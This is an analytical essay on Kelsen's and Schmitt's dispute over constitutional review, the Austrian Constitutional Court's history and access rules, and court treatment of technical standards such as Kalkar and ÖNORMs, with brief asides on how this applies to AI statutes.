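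Public bodies may not want to start a case, as the idle Czechoslovak court had shown. Kelsen's most original remedy was a constitutional advocate, an official with a role much like that of a public prosecutor at a criminal court. The advocate would have a duty to bring a case against any rule he considered unlawful, and would need every possible guarantee of independence from government and parliament. Kelsen did not explain who would appoint this official. The advocate would also have had considerable power, because he would have decided which doubts deserved a case.

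Kelsen thought it most important that a parliamentary minority be able to challenge a statute, but he left the size of that minority open. Jellinek had attacked simple majorities in 1885 for evading two-thirds requirements. When this happens, the outvoted members have the strongest reason to object, and Kelsen thought the mere threat of a case might restrain the majority. A minority could also challenge a national statute in a country without a federal structure, which has no state governments to do so.

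Kelsen suggested that a constitution might allow annulment only within three to five years of a rule's entry into force. He thought it highly questionable to annul a statute that had applied for many years without challenge. The limit would give people certainty, but it fits poorly with his main argument that a constitution is only a wish if unconstitutional statutes cannot be annulled. Once the period had passed, the court could not annul even a plainly unconstitutional statute, including one whose defects became visible only after years of application.

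The court also needed a way to annul a statute without leaving its subject unregulated. Delaying the annulment had the same drawback as in Austria, because the statute would still govern the case that had prompted the review, and courts would have less reason to request one. Kelsen therefore found it attractive to annul the statute at once and restore the law it had replaced. The referring court could then disregard the annulled statute, and parliament could take its time writing a new one.

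Kelsen wanted the court to decide whether annulling a statute revived the law it had replaced, since the older law might be obsolete. A possible exception was a statute that only repealed another, because annulling it would be pointless unless the repealed law returned. Kelsen conceded that the power to revive laws would make the court even more legislative than annulment alone. A court that chooses whether an old law applies again is no longer a purely negative legislator, even if parliament once passed that law.

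Kelsen thought the court should review statutes by applying only positive law, meaning rules that some authority has enacted, and not natural law. He warned drafters against using words such as "justice", "freedom", "equality" and "decency" in a constitution without defining them. People's ideas of justice differ with their interests, he argued, so judges could use the word to annul any statute they thought unjust. That would give them a degree of power he called "altogether intolerable". He wanted constitutions to state any limits on the content of statutes as precisely as possible.

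### Schmitt's objection

Schmitt argued in a chapter heading of his book that whoever authoritatively settles the content of a doubtful constitutional provision is in substance making constitutional law, not adjudicating. Ordinary statutes usually give judges something definite to apply, but constitutional provisions are often too vague for that, so a court that interprets them has to make a political choice and present it as a legal conclusion. Schmitt expected this to politicise the courts without removing the politics from constitutional conflict.

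In *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Vinx reconstructs Schmitt's objection as a dilemma. Schmitt conceded that any court could refuse to apply a statute that obviously violated the written constitution, so no special court was necessary for these cases, which he thought rare. More often, people disagree about whether a statute violates the constitution. A court that settled the disagreement would be deciding what the constitution means in place of the people who made it.

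Kelsen and Schmitt's disagreement about the court rested on different ideas of a constitution. For Kelsen, a constitution was a set of legal rules that the prescribed majority could amend. Schmitt distinguished those rules from what he considered the real constitution, a people's fundamental decision about its form of political life. Germany had made that decision in 1918, choosing a democratic, federal republic under the rule of law. He held that not even a constitutional amendment could overturn it. Schmitt wanted stricter limits on parliament than Kelsen did, but opposed letting judges enforce them.

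Schmitt gave the role of guardian of the constitution to the president of the Reich. He thought parliament could not fill this role because it had become a battleground for parties that pursued the interests of their own groups. The whole people elected the president, who could claim to speak for them against the parties. Article 48 of the German constitution also let the president take emergency measures, and from 1930 chancellors governed mainly through presidential decrees because parliament had no working majority.

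Schmitt opened the book with earlier guardians of the constitution, including one whose title meant little. The French constitution of 1799 made a senate its guardian, but the senate did not act in that role until 3 April 1814, when it deposed Napoleon, who had already lost the war, for violating the constitution.

### Kelsen's reply

Kelsen's review, *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?*, attacked the assumption that a decision must be either judicial or political. He argued that every judicial decision has a political element, because a general rule never fully determines the individual case and the judge has to choose among the possibilities it leaves open. Legislators usually have more options, but the difference is one of degree. In Kelsen's view, Schmitt could separate law from politics so sharply only by assuming that judges mechanically read a finished answer out of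 a statute.

The argument follows from the theory of steps, in which every authority both applies law and creates it. It also rebuts the claim that a court cannot decide a question when the meaning of the text is in doubt. Much of the work of civil and criminal judges is deciding what disputed provisions mean, and nobody concludes that they are covertly legislating.

Kelsen readily admitted that a constitutional court's power was considerable and political, as *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review* stresses, and he defended it on political grounds. He argued that the court protects a minority against a majority that breaks the rules, and that in a federation it settles conflicts over powers because the opposing governments cannot judge such conflicts impartially.

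Kelsen applied the same reasoning to Schmitt's proposal to make the president guardian of the constitution. He argued that a guardian should not be a party to the disputes it decides, but the president and the government were among the authorities most likely to exceed their powers, especially under Article 48. To Kelsen, the proposal revived the royalist doctrine that had made the monarch the constitution's guardian.

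### Who decides when the text is vague

Schmitt's diagnosis is hard to dismiss when the text is vague, and Kelsen had conceded much of it two years earlier. Kelsen's warning about "justice" rests on the same observation, that an undefined ideal gives judges no direction and leaves them to make a political choice. The reply that all judging involves choice does not fully answer this point. Even if constitutional and ordinary judging differ only in degree, the difference matters, because parliament can correct a misreading of an ordinary statute by simple majority, while correcting a constitutional court may take a constitutional amendment.

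Kelsen's remedy for vague clauses was better drafting, but a court that already has to apply a vague clause cannot rewrite it. He was also inconsistent about which standards a court could use. In one passage he treats equality before the law, free expression and property as real limits on what statutes may contain, but in another he treats "freedom" and "equality" as empty ideals. He admitted that the difference would be easy to blur. His claim that the constitution largely determines a constitutional court's decisions is weakest for clauses of this type, which make up much of such courts' work.

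A constitution can be precise about the wrong things. The German constitution of 1919 let ordinary statutes restrict the classic individual rights but not some privileges of particular groups. Vinx points out that a public official's right to see his personnel file therefore had stronger protection than any of the classic rights. A court that followed the text faithfully would have had to protect that right more strongly than freedom of speech.

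Schmitt's conclusion that a court should therefore not decide is less convincing. Removing the court leaves the clause just as vague and lets someone else choose how to interpret it. If parliament decides, the majority judges its own statute. Kelsen wanted judges to hear both sides in public, whereas Schmitt's president would have had no such duty and at least as much freedom as a court. Vinx adds that Schmitt invoked individual rights against parliament but let the president override them to protect the political order.

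Schmitt thought a special court unnecessary for obvious violations because any judge could refuse to apply the statute. This half of his dilemma also fails, because courts can disagree about which violations are obvious, and such refusals would bring back the contradictory rulings that had led Kelsen to centralise review. Many disputes also fall between the obvious and the wholly open. For example, it can be contested whether a federation or its states may regulate railways, yet the constitution's wording and structure may still make one answer better than another. A court's ruling on such a question is final because disputes have to end, but it can still be wrong.

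Today's critics of constitutional review use an argument close to Schmitt's but want parliament to have the last word. They accept that democracy needs basic rights, but argue that citizens who reasonably disagree about what those rights mean should settle the matter by voting. Kelsen seems vulnerable to this criticism because he defended majority rule as the way to let the most people live under laws they support. A supermajority requirement lets a minority keep a law that most people no longer want.

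The 2026 defence of Kelsen replies that majority rule is legitimate only if today's minority has a real chance of becoming tomorrow's majority. Fair elections, free speech and freedom of association protect that chance, and a majority has an obvious motive to weaken them. The argument supports judicial review under a vague clause on speech or elections, where parliament has a stake in the answer. It gives much less support to review under an equally vague clause on property or economic freedom, because a majority that gets economic policy wrong can still lose the next election.

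A court case in 1932 tested both men's positions. On 20 July Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg to depose the government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia challenged the takeover in the Staatsgerichtshof, where Schmitt represented the Reich. On 25 October the court ruled that Prussia had not violated its duties and that the Reich could not permanently remove Prussia's ministers. But it accepted the temporary takeover as a public security measure, so the Reich kept control of the Prussian administration.

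According to Vinx, Schmitt thought the court should not have reviewed the substance of the decree at all. Kelsen thought it had failed, out of deference to the president, to annul a decree it seemed to consider unconstitutional, and that a proper constitutional court could have avoided this outcome. The case undermines Schmitt's idea of the president as a neutral guardian, since the president had signed the disputed decree. It also gives some support to his doubts about courts, because "public security" was vague enough to allow a compromise that satisfied neither side. Kelsen's preferred court could have annulled the decree, but under the German constitution the president was responsible for carrying out the state court's judgments.

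## The court's record, its removal and its later reforms, 1921–2015

By the time the German state court ruled on the Prussian takeover in 1932, Austria's Constitutional Court had been annulling statutes for a decade, and Kelsen had already lost his seat on it. Bezemek (2012), in *A Kelsenian model of constitutional adjudication*, reports that the court annulled three federal and nine Land statutes between June 1921 and May 1932. He takes the figures from Theo Öhlinger, a jurist and former substitute judge of the court. The total of twelve was more than that of all other European constitutional courts combined, but averaged only about one statute a year.

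### Rulings of the first decade

The court first used its power to review a statute on its own initiative in 1922. It was hearing a challenge to a minor Viennese ordinance on cleaning fees, and Kelsen persuaded the other judges to also examine the city's Act on House Caretakers, which the ordinance implemented. The court annulled both. Techet (2024), in *The role of the judiciary*, quotes the minutes of the deliberations, in which Friedrich Austerlitz, a Social Democratic judge, warned of serious social consequences. Kelsen replied that practical considerations must not keep the court from examining a statute. Austerlitz also edited the party's newspaper, which accused the court of acting as a censor over legislation.

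In the minutes, Kelsen also describes the court's work more frankly than in his 1929 paper, where he held that the constitution largely determined the court's answers. In October 1922 the judges had to classify a law on the routes of power lines. Kelsen told them that they could also classify it differently, and that the court would be creating law by deciding. He added that when they set up the court, everyone had known this might happen.

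In 1928 the court declined to use this freedom. The government of the Land of Vorarlberg challenged the federal Renting Act as an expropriation that did not serve the public interest. The court upheld the act, reasoning that judges could not define "public interest", so parliament alone had to weigh the competing interests. According to Techet, the Christian Social judges voted against the act and the independent, liberal and Social Democratic judges voted for it. Vorarlberg's challenge concerned property rather than its own powers, so governments did occasionally use abstract review as broadly as the 1920 text allowed.

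Öhlinger's *Die Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit in Österreich* treats the rent ruling as typical of its period. For decades the court refused to derive firm limits on parliament from the vague rights of 1867. A company that invoked its property rights against a costly safety duty would probably have lost before those judges.

Another 1928 case tested delayed annulment. On 16 November the court annulled Vienna's law on the street police because the city should have waited for a federal framework law. It gave the legislature the maximum six months to respond, but the parties in the federal parliament could not agree on a framework. In May 1929 parliament had to pass a constitutional amendment to extend the deadline to 30 November. Scheuner (1931), in *Die Reform der österreichischen Bundes-Verfassung vom Jahre 1929*, reports that people feared a legal vacuum after that date. Because of this experience,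 parliament raised the maximum delay to one year and adopted the revival of earlier law that Kelsen had recommended. The government had already included this revival in a 1925 draft.

### The marriage cases

The dispute that did the court most harm was about remarriage, not about whether a statute was constitutional. Austrian law did not allow Catholics to divorce and remarry, but it let the governor of a Land grant dispensation from impediments to marriage. After 1918 the Social Democratic governor of Lower Austria, which then included Vienna, gave separated Catholics these dispensations almost automatically. Ordinary courts then declared the new marriages void, and the couples could not know whether they were married.

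In 1926 the Constitutional Court accepted these judgments, with Kelsen in the minority. A year later he convinced his colleagues to treat the matter as a conflict of jurisdiction between the administration and the courts, which Article 138 allowed the Constitutional Court to settle, and to decide it in the administration's favour. Whether any such conflict existed was highly controversial. Critics argued that the governor and the courts had answered different questions, because the governor had decided whether to grant a dispensation and the courts had decided whether the later marriage was valid.

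The ruling gave relief to people whom parliament had left in uncertainty, but conservatives accused the court of seizing legislative power. Ehs (2013), in *Felix Frankfurter, Hans Kelsen, and the Practice of Judicial Review*, reports that all the judges appointed by the Christian Social Party voted against upholding the dispensations and all the others voted for it. Newspapers attacked Kelsen personally, with insults such as "harem-keeper". Ehs also cites the legal scholar Robert Walter, who concluded from the court's minutes that Kelsen's vote was politically motivated and legally weak. Kelsen had been in touch for years with a society that campaigned to reform marriage law.

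The court annulled no general rule in this dispute, but its ruling decided in practice whether many separated Catholics could remarry. Limiting a constitutional court's power over general rules to annulment does not keep it out of politics if it also decides other kinds of case.

### The amendment of 1929

After the federal government had lost the marriage dispute and several clashes with Vienna, which the Social Democrats governed, the Christian Social Party and its allies demanded that the court be "depoliticised". Their complaint had some basis, because the parties had divided the seats among themselves. Ehs describes an agreement of July 1921 under which four judges came from the Christian Socials, three from the Social Democrats and one from the Greater German People's Party, while four others, including Kelsen, counted as neutral.

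The amendment of 7 December 1929 fixed the court at 14 members. The federal president appointed all of them, but had to choose from other people's proposals:

| Who proposed | Members | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 8, including the president and vice-president | 3 |
| Nationalrat | 3 | 2 |
| Bundesrat | 3 | 1 |

The amendment also required judges to have legal training and excluded serving politicians and party employees, both of which Kelsen had recommended in his 1929 paper. His pupil Merkl agreed that members of parliament should not judge parliament's statutes, but thought the new appointment rules had merely changed the court's political leaning.

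The existing judges had been elected for life, so new rules for future vacancies would have changed little for years. Parliament therefore ended all their terms on 15 February 1930. Scheuner, who shared many of the critics' doubts about the old court, called this a deep intrusion into the judiciary and noted that most of the judges did not return. Kelsen lost his seat and left Vienna. In a letter of 1938, he attributed his departure to the conflict between the government and the court. The new judges soon reversed the marriage rulings and said that correcting unsatisfactory laws was the legislature's task.

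Life tenure had protected the judges from ministers and from a simple majority, but not from a constitutional amendment. The opposition Social Democrats helped to remove the court, even though it mostly protected the opposition. They held more than 40% of the seats in the Nationalrat, enough to block an amendment, and Scheuner describes the reform as a compromise with them.

The amendment also allowed the Supreme Court and the Administrative Court to refer statutes to the constitutional court, as Scheuner and Öhlinger both say. The amended Article 140 lists both courts as applicants, whereas the 1920 text lists neither, and Kelsen's own 1942 article describes how they made such referrals. Kelsen nevertheless wrote there that the amendment "did not alter the jurisdiction of the Court". This is accurate if he meant only the court's power to annul statutes, but it is wrong about the court's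 work in general, because the amendment also removed its jurisdiction over disputes about the pay and employment of public officials.

The same amendment therefore widened access to the constitutional court and gave the government influence over appointments. Scheuner considered the two changes unrelated and saw the referrals as a technical improvement to the rule of law. For litigants in ordinary courts, the referrals were the more lasting change, although a case still had to reach one of the country's highest courts before a judge could refer the statute.

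### How the government disabled the court in 1933

In March 1933 the three presidents of the Nationalrat resigned during a dispute over a vote. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss, a Christian Social, declared that parliament had eliminated itself, and he prevented it from meeting again. His government ruled by ordinance, relying on a 1917 emergency act meant for the wartime economy.

Vienna, still under Social Democratic control, challenged several of these ordinances before the Constitutional Court. The drafters of 1920 had given the Länder a right of challenge for this kind of case. Judges close to the government resigned, and on 23 May the government issued an ordinance that barred the judges whom parliament had proposed from sitting unless all the seats in that group were filled. Since the Nationalrat no longer met, nobody could propose replacements, and the court no longer had enough members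 to hold a session.

The government never had to defend its ordinances in court. The ordinance of 23 May may have been the most plainly unlawful, but only the Constitutional Court could annul it, and the ordinance kept that court from sitting. Centralised review has this weakness by design. Under diffuse review, the government would have had to silence every court in the country, although ordinary judges can also give way to pressure.

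Kelsen wrote in 1942 that the executive could easily misuse the ordinance power to suppress parliament. He pointed out that the government had enacted Austria's authoritarian constitution of 1934 by ordinance. After the Second World War, the republic returned to the 1920 constitution, as amended in 1929, and the Constitutional Court resumed its work. The appointment rules that Kelsen condemned still apply in substance.

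The court does not vote by party, although governing parties still share out its seats, according to Öhlinger. He took part in well over a hundred cases as a substitute judge between the late 1970s and 1989 and remembers only one vote that followed party lines exactly. The court publishes neither dissenting opinions nor vote counts, so outsiders cannot check his recollection.

### Who can bring a case now

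Much of what lawyers now associate with the Austrian model came decades after Kelsen left. The table shows how access to review of statutes grew.

| Who can start a review | Condition | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government or a Land government | Only against the other side's statutes | 1920 |
| The Constitutional Court itself | It has to apply the statute in another case | 1920 |
| Supreme Court and Administrative Court | They have to apply the statute in a pending case | 1929 |
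| Appellate courts | They have to apply the statute in a pending case | 1975 |
| One third of the Nationalrat | Only against federal statutes | 1975 |
| One third of a Land parliament | Only against that Land's statutes, and if its constitution allows | 1975 |
| A person whose rights the statute directly infringes | No court or authority had to issue a decision first | 1975 |
| First-instance administrative courts | They have to apply the statute in a pending case | 2014 |
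| A party to a civil or criminal case | An ordinary court has decided the case at first instance | 2015 |

The current text, reproduced in Jusline's *Art. 140 B-VG* (2024), no longer lists particular courts but lets "a court" apply, so a judge at the lowest level can refer a statute.

A parliamentary minority could challenge laws before the court only from 1975, though Kelsen had valued this route most. The two large parties still cooperated on constitutional matters then, and according to Öhlinger, such challenges became a tool of the opposition in the years after 2000, when a coalition without the Social Democrats took office. Bezemek says they are often the last stage of a political argument over principle. For AI law, this route means that a developer or a citizens' group no longer has to persuade a government to bring a challenge, but it still has to persuade a third of the chamber's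 members.

Until 2015, parties to ordinary lawsuits could ask a judge to refer a statute to the Constitutional Court but could not insist. Bezemek found that ordinary courts often settled constitutional doubts themselves, although the constitution obliged them to refer such questions. In December 1992 the Supreme Court declined a party's request to refer a provision that the Constitutional Court had been reviewing on its own initiative for 13 days. The Constitutional Court later annulled the provision, so the party had been right about the law but had no means of taking the question to that court.

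Parliament adopted the remedy in June 2013, and it took effect on 1 January 2015. Someone who loses a civil or criminal case at first instance can now appeal and, at the same time, ask the Constitutional Court to review the statute applied in the judgment. The court may decline an application that lacks sufficient prospect of success, as it did in a decision published by Jusline. A developer fined by a criminal court could therefore apply to the Constitutional Court without the criminal judge's agreement.

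### The test for an individual application

Austria modelled the individual application on German law. A person or company must show that the statute itself infringes their rights, without a court judgment or administrative decision. The court has narrowed these conditions, as Bezemek describes.

The effect on the applicant must be legal. In 1977 the owner of a hot dog stand challenged an ordinance that banned vehicles from turning, because the ban made the stand harder to reach. The court rejected the application because the ordinance restricted drivers but did not change the stand owner's rights or duties, and the loss of customers was merely an economic effect.

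The interference must also be actual, not just possible, and the statute must define it clearly. The applicant must have no other reasonable way to bring the question before the court. If an authority will have to issue a decision anyway, the applicant normally has to wait and contest that decision. But the court does not expect people to commit an offence just to challenge the law in the resulting proceedings.

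A statute that orders developers to assess a model's risks before release would probably meet this test. It would impose the duty directly, and a developer could otherwise get a ruling only by breaking the law and waiting for a fine. If the statute instead allowed a regulator to order an assessment, the developer would have to wait for the order. A hospital that pays more for the model because of the duty is in the same position as the stand owner. People who fear that the duty is too weak would find it even harder to meet the test, because a rule addressed to developers does not change their own legal position.

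### What the court will examine

Once a case is admissible, the court considers only the objections the applicant has raised. The application must explain in detail why the provision is unconstitutional, and the court dismisses it if those reasons fail, even if a different argument would have succeeded. When the court acts on its own initiative, it is likewise limited to the doubts it stated at the start.

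Section 209 of Austria's Penal Code punished certain homosexual conduct between adults and minors. The court dismissed an application against it in 1989, then annulled the section in 2002 after a challenge on other grounds. A dismissal therefore does not rule out a later challenge on different grounds, but the provision stays in force in the meantime. An AI developer that challenged a disclosure duty only as a breach of property rights could lose even if the duty also violated freedom of expression.

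In 1996 the court confirmed that it cannot create a law that a legislature has failed to pass. It can influence what legislatures do by stating what the constitution requires, but it depends on them to respond. The court used a vague clause in the State Treaty of 1955 to develop criteria for when towns with a Slovene minority in Carinthia, Austria's southernmost Land, must have bilingual place-name signs. The Land government under Jörg Haider refused to comply for years. The signs went up only after public pressure led to a compromise with the federal government.

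Where parliament has acted, the judges have become much more demanding than their predecessors of 1928. In the 1950s and 1960s they annulled many statutes for leaving too much to the administration, because Article 18 of the constitution requires all administrative action to be based on statute. An AI law that stated a duty in one line and left its content to officials would have been at clear risk of annulment, although Öhlinger notes that the court has since applied this rule less strictly. From the 1980s, partly under the influence of the European Court of Human Rights, the judges also began to ask whether a restriction served a public interest, was suitable for its purpose and was proportionate. They struck down the system of limited taxi licences on these grounds in 1986.

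Parliament has often overridden such rulings. In Austria any federal statute can contain clauses of constitutional rank if two thirds of the Nationalrat agree, and Öhlinger estimates that about 500 such clauses exist. Some restore rules the court had annulled, and others serve only to shield a rule from review from the start. A broad coalition could protect an AI statute in the same way. The practice fits Kelsen's view that an unconstitutional statute is merely one passed without the required majority, and most Austrian jurists long accepted the practice as proper in a parliamentary democracy.

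The court has since held that a constitutional clause may amount to a total revision of the constitution, which needs a referendum, if it cuts back the court's power of review or seriously undermines fundamental rights. In 2001 it annulled a constitutional clause for this reason. As of 2013, Öhlinger knew of no other case.

### Annulment and caseload today

The court can now delay an annulment by up to 18 months, long enough for an amendment as quick as the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act. When it does, the constitution now exempts the case that prompted the review from the delay, which removes the drawback of delayed annulment that Kelsen had described. The unconstitutional statute normally continues to apply to everyone else until the deadline.

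Statute review is a small part of the court's work. According to Bezemek, the court ruled on more than 5,400 applications in 2009, of which only 379 were requests to review general rules. About 5,000 concerned decisions by administrative authorities or the asylum court, and the judges declined to hear more than 90% of complaints of this kind. They annulled 56 statutes at least in part that year. Öhlinger counts individual provisions instead, and reports that the court annulled about half of those it fully reviewed, 23 of 43 in 2010 and 24 of 46 in 2011. Because the units differ, these figures do not show a decline after 2009.

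In its report on 2024, the Austrian constitutional court described the number of complaints and applications as persistently high (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2026). The total fell slightly in 2025, but the workload stayed heavy because the questions were complex, according to the Italian constitutional court's summary of the next annual report (Corte costituzionale, 2026).

Much of the statute review now comes through the later routes. The Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Gesetzesprüfungsverfahren* (2026) lists reviews as of 20 January 2026, including a party's application against Vienna's law on basic support for asylum seekers and an individual application against a disciplinary rule for lawyers. One section of Upper Austria's building code appears twice, because the court opened a review on its own initiative and other courts referred the same section.

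## Technical standards and technical facts before the courts, 1978–2024

The Austrian constitutional court annulled many statutes under Article 18 of the constitution because they left too much to officials. Article 18 is hard to satisfy in statutes about technology. Parliament must either write technical limits into the statute and amend them whenever engineers learn something new, or leave the limits to officials or private experts. Germany's Constitutional Court dealt with this choice in 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor.

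### The Kalkar reactor

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a plant could get a licence only if its operator took every precaution that the state of science and technology required to prevent damage. In December 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a breeder at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the local administrative court. The appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeders, because plutonium had serious implications for public safety and citizens' rights. It referred the Act to the Constitutional Court.

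The constitutional judges first applied their earlier case law, which required parliament itself to make all the crucial decisions in fundamental areas, especially where a rule affects basic rights. Permitting nuclear power was one of these decisions, because it had far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions. The rules on licensing plants were another. The court found that parliament had done enough on both, because the Act covered fast breeders and set the essential conditions for building, operating and modifying a plant. Parliament did not also have to declare that it accepted a breeder's risks, since it bore the political responsibility in any case.

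The appeal court had also doubted whether the safety standard was precise enough. To address this doubt, the judges compared three phrases that a statute can use to refer to technical knowledge.

| Phrase in the statute | What authorities and courts must establish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | The majority opinion among practitioners | Simple to apply, but lags behind new technology |
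| State of the art | What technology can now achieve, even without general recognition or long practical use | More up to date, but the facts are harder to establish |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions current scientific knowledge calls for | The most demanding: if engineers cannot yet build a necessary precaution, the plant gets no licence |

The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding phrase, and the court upheld it. The judges reasoned that rigid rules would hold back technical progress and leave people less safe. An open standard becomes stricter as knowledge grows, which they called "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They accepted some legal uncertainty in return, because parliament would otherwise have had to pass impractical rules or none.

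The Act did not require absolute safety, and it left the licensing authority to decide how much risk was acceptable. But the judges read into it a principle that the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and that the more serious the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be. They considered the executive better equipped than parliament to assess such risks and keep adjusting the safeguards.

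The EU's duty to assess systemic risks from AI models is similarly open-ended. Under the reasoning in Kalkar, that alone would not make a national statute unconstitutional. But the German judges relied on a public authority to decide which risks were acceptable before anyone could build the plant. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and the regulator checks them, so Kalkar gives weaker support to this arrangement.

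The court also said that the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a law if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. Parliament had no such duty yet at Kalkar, because the reactor was only a prototype and a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. The judges declined to take evidence on the dangers that the appeal court feared, since these depended mainly on future political developments. They held that courts should not substitute their judgment for that of the political branches where no legal criteria exist for assessing an uncertain situation.

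This duty to reconsider is difficult to enforce, because the court left the political bodies to judge whether the dangers had become probable. A court with Kelsen's powers could not order parliament to act either, and could only annul the outdated law once somebody brought a new case. Political decisions, not a court ruling, eventually ended the Kalkar project. Its builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never went into operation, and the government abandoned it in 1991.

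### Static and dynamic references

Many statutes name a specific document, often a standard that a private institute publishes and revises, instead of using a general phrase such as "state of the art". Austrian constitutional law distinguishes between static and dynamic references to such documents. A static reference adopts one fixed version, such as the edition of March 2012. A dynamic reference adopts whichever version is current when someone applies the statute, including any written after the statute was passed.

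In a chapter of Land Oberösterreich's *Linzer Legistik-Gespräche 2015* (2016), the proceedings of a conference on legislative drafting, Meinrad Handstanger compares referring to an outside text in a statute with photographing that text into it. Parliament has seen the text it adopts by static reference, but with a dynamic reference the outside body can later change what the statute requires without a vote in parliament.

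Austria's Constitutional Court forbids dynamic references to the rules of another lawmaker. In its leading decision, from 1970, it held that a legislature that makes such a reference gives up its own power. The doctrine grew out of federalism. If a Land adopts a federal statute "as amended from time to time", the federal parliament in effect legislates for the Land in a field that the constitution reserved for the Land.

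Handstanger adds two objections. Article 18 requires Parliament to determine what officials may do, and it cannot do this by referring to a text whose future content it cannot foresee. The public must also be able to find the rules that bind it, so the outside text has to appear in a publication comparable to the official gazette. Parliament may still refer dynamically to its own statutes and to EU law that Austria has to implement.

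Christoph Bezemek disputed the ban in 2014, arguing that a dynamic reference does not formally transfer any power, because the legislature adopts only the content of the outside rule and can stop doing so. He also thought that a more flexible reading of Article 18 could allow such references. Handstanger replies that the outside body still gains the power to shape the law in substance, which defeats the purpose of dividing powers between lawmakers. This reply is convincing for a federation, where the constitution assigns each subject to one legislature. It is less obviously right for technical standards, because no constitution assigns technical questions, such as the required strength of concrete, to a particular parliament.

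A case about asylum law illustrates the ban. In 2001 parliament added a sentence to the Asylum Act that made "legal acts of the Council of the European Union" relevant to whether a third country was safe for asylum seekers. According to the Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling (Verfassungsgerichtshof, *RS Vfgh 2003/10/3 G49/03 ua*, 2003), the sentence did not identify the acts. A parliamentary committee had mentioned the EU's body of asylum rules, but the judges found this highly indefinite too.

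The court then considered whether it could save the sentence by reading it as merely pointing to EU law that already applied directly in Austria, or as implementing EU law as Austria was obliged to do. It rejected both readings. The sentence turned another lawmaker's acts into Austrian law where they would not otherwise have applied, so it had to meet the same strict requirements as a reference from one Austrian legislature to another. The court annulled the sentence in October 2003 and ordered that nobody apply it any longer, even to earlier events, because it was unworkable anyway.

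A 2007 case on technical standards ended differently. ASFINAG, the state-owned company that builds Austria's motorways, challenged two provisions of the Public Procurement Act. The provisions required public bodies to use suitable guidelines when writing tender documents and contract terms, and gave ÖNORMs as an example. ÖNORMs are the standards of the Austrian Standards Institute, a private body. A public body could depart from the guidelines on individual points if it recorded its reasons.

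ASFINAG argued that the Act made the institute a substitute legislature, since public bodies had to use whatever ÖNORMs were current at the time of the tender. One ÖNORM limited a contractor's liability for slight negligence to 5% of the contract price, even if the damage was far greater. The institute also charged for copies. The government replied that guidelines were not binding rules, and that ASFINAG regularly sent representatives to the committees that wrote them.

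The Verfassungsgerichtshof dismissed the challenge in *G 174/06-7* (2007). It distinguished a dynamic reference from *Anknüpfung*, or linking, in which a statute makes an outside rule one of the facts on which its own application depends. A statute may do this provided that officials apply the statute and not the outside rule. The court thought linking was even more acceptable for technical standards. Parliament could tell public bodies to use recognised standards, just as it could refer to the state of the art, as long as it did not declare the standards binding. The court repeated the general distinction in a February 2020 decision, which Jusline summarises.

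The judges also rejected ASFINAG's other arguments. They held that "suitable guidelines" was precise enough because a public body with the necessary expertise could tell which guidelines its industry normally used. The duty restricted ASFINAG's freedom of contract, which the right to property protects, but standard terms made bids easier to compare and so saved public money. The restriction was proportionate because the Act left wide room for departures.

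The difference between linking and referring is small. A public body that has to follow an ÖNORM on most points will notice little difference between a standard it must "use" and one that binds it, and the institute can change the content of either. The ruling makes most sense if the freedom to depart from the standard is decisive, because Parliament then still sets the rule and the institute only supplies a default. But the court's definition of linking does not mention that freedom, which the court discussed only when it assessed proportionality.

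By this reasoning, an Austrian statute could probably require AI developers to take account of the current edition of a code of practice and explain any departures. A statute that required them to comply with the code "as amended" would risk annulment if the court treated the code's drafters as another lawmaker. The risk would grow if the code also referred to a third document. Handstanger calls this a chain reference and considers it problematic for both legal certainty and public access to the law. The EU's code has this kind of structure because it relies on each developer's own safety framework.

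### When a standard becomes part of an ordinance

Parliament or a ministry can also adopt a standard openly. An ÖNORM is normally only a recommendation, as Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, confirmed in *RS Vwgh 2019/11/12 Ra 2019/16/0168* (2019). Under section 9 of the Standards Act (JUSLINE, *§ 9 NormG 2016 Verbindlicherklärung rein österreichischer Normen*), a statute or ordinance can make all or part of a purely Austrian standard binding. If the federation does this, it must make the standard's text as easy to access as the statute or ordinance itself. The standard then counts as part of that statute or ordinance.

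The Constitutional Court had taken a similar position earlier, in disputes about copyright. In 1994 the government printed a whole ÖNORM on public procurement in the Federal Law Gazette and made it binding, but the institute kept charging for reproduction. According to Jusline's summary, the court held that the standard had lost its copyright protection and that the institute was not entitled to the fee.

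In 2013 a law firm went further and challenged the institute's monopoly on reproducing standards. The firm wanted to print ÖNORM B 1600, a standard on barrier-free building, in a book on construction law, but the institute refused permission to publish the text free of charge. Tyrol had made the standard binding by ordinance without printing it in its gazette. Instead, it let people read the standard at a government office during opening hours.

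In *TE Vfgh Beschluss 2014/12/10 G104/2013* (2014), the Verfassungsgerichtshof held that Tyrol had made the standard's content its own by declaring it binding. The monopoly therefore no longer applied to this text, and the firm could print it without paying. This meant that the law the firm was challenging did not affect its rights, so the court rejected the application as inadmissible. The court expressly left open whether Tyrol's way of publishing the standard was lawful.

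These rulings concern copying, but they also affect constitutional review. If the text of a standard is part of an ordinance, the court can examine it under Article 139 like the rest of the ordinance. This fits Kelsen's advice to exclude rules that private parties help to make, because the public authority that adopts the standard becomes responsible for it. Until an authority adopts the standard, the court can examine only the statute or ordinance that mentions it.

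Under the current wording in JUSLINE's *Art. 139 B-VG*, individuals and parties to court cases can challenge ordinances as they can statutes. The Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about the administration, can also challenge federal ordinances without a pending case or any injury to itself. The Board closely resembles the constitutional advocate Kelsen proposed in 1929, although it cannot challenge statutes in this way and has no express duty to challenge every unlawful ordinance.

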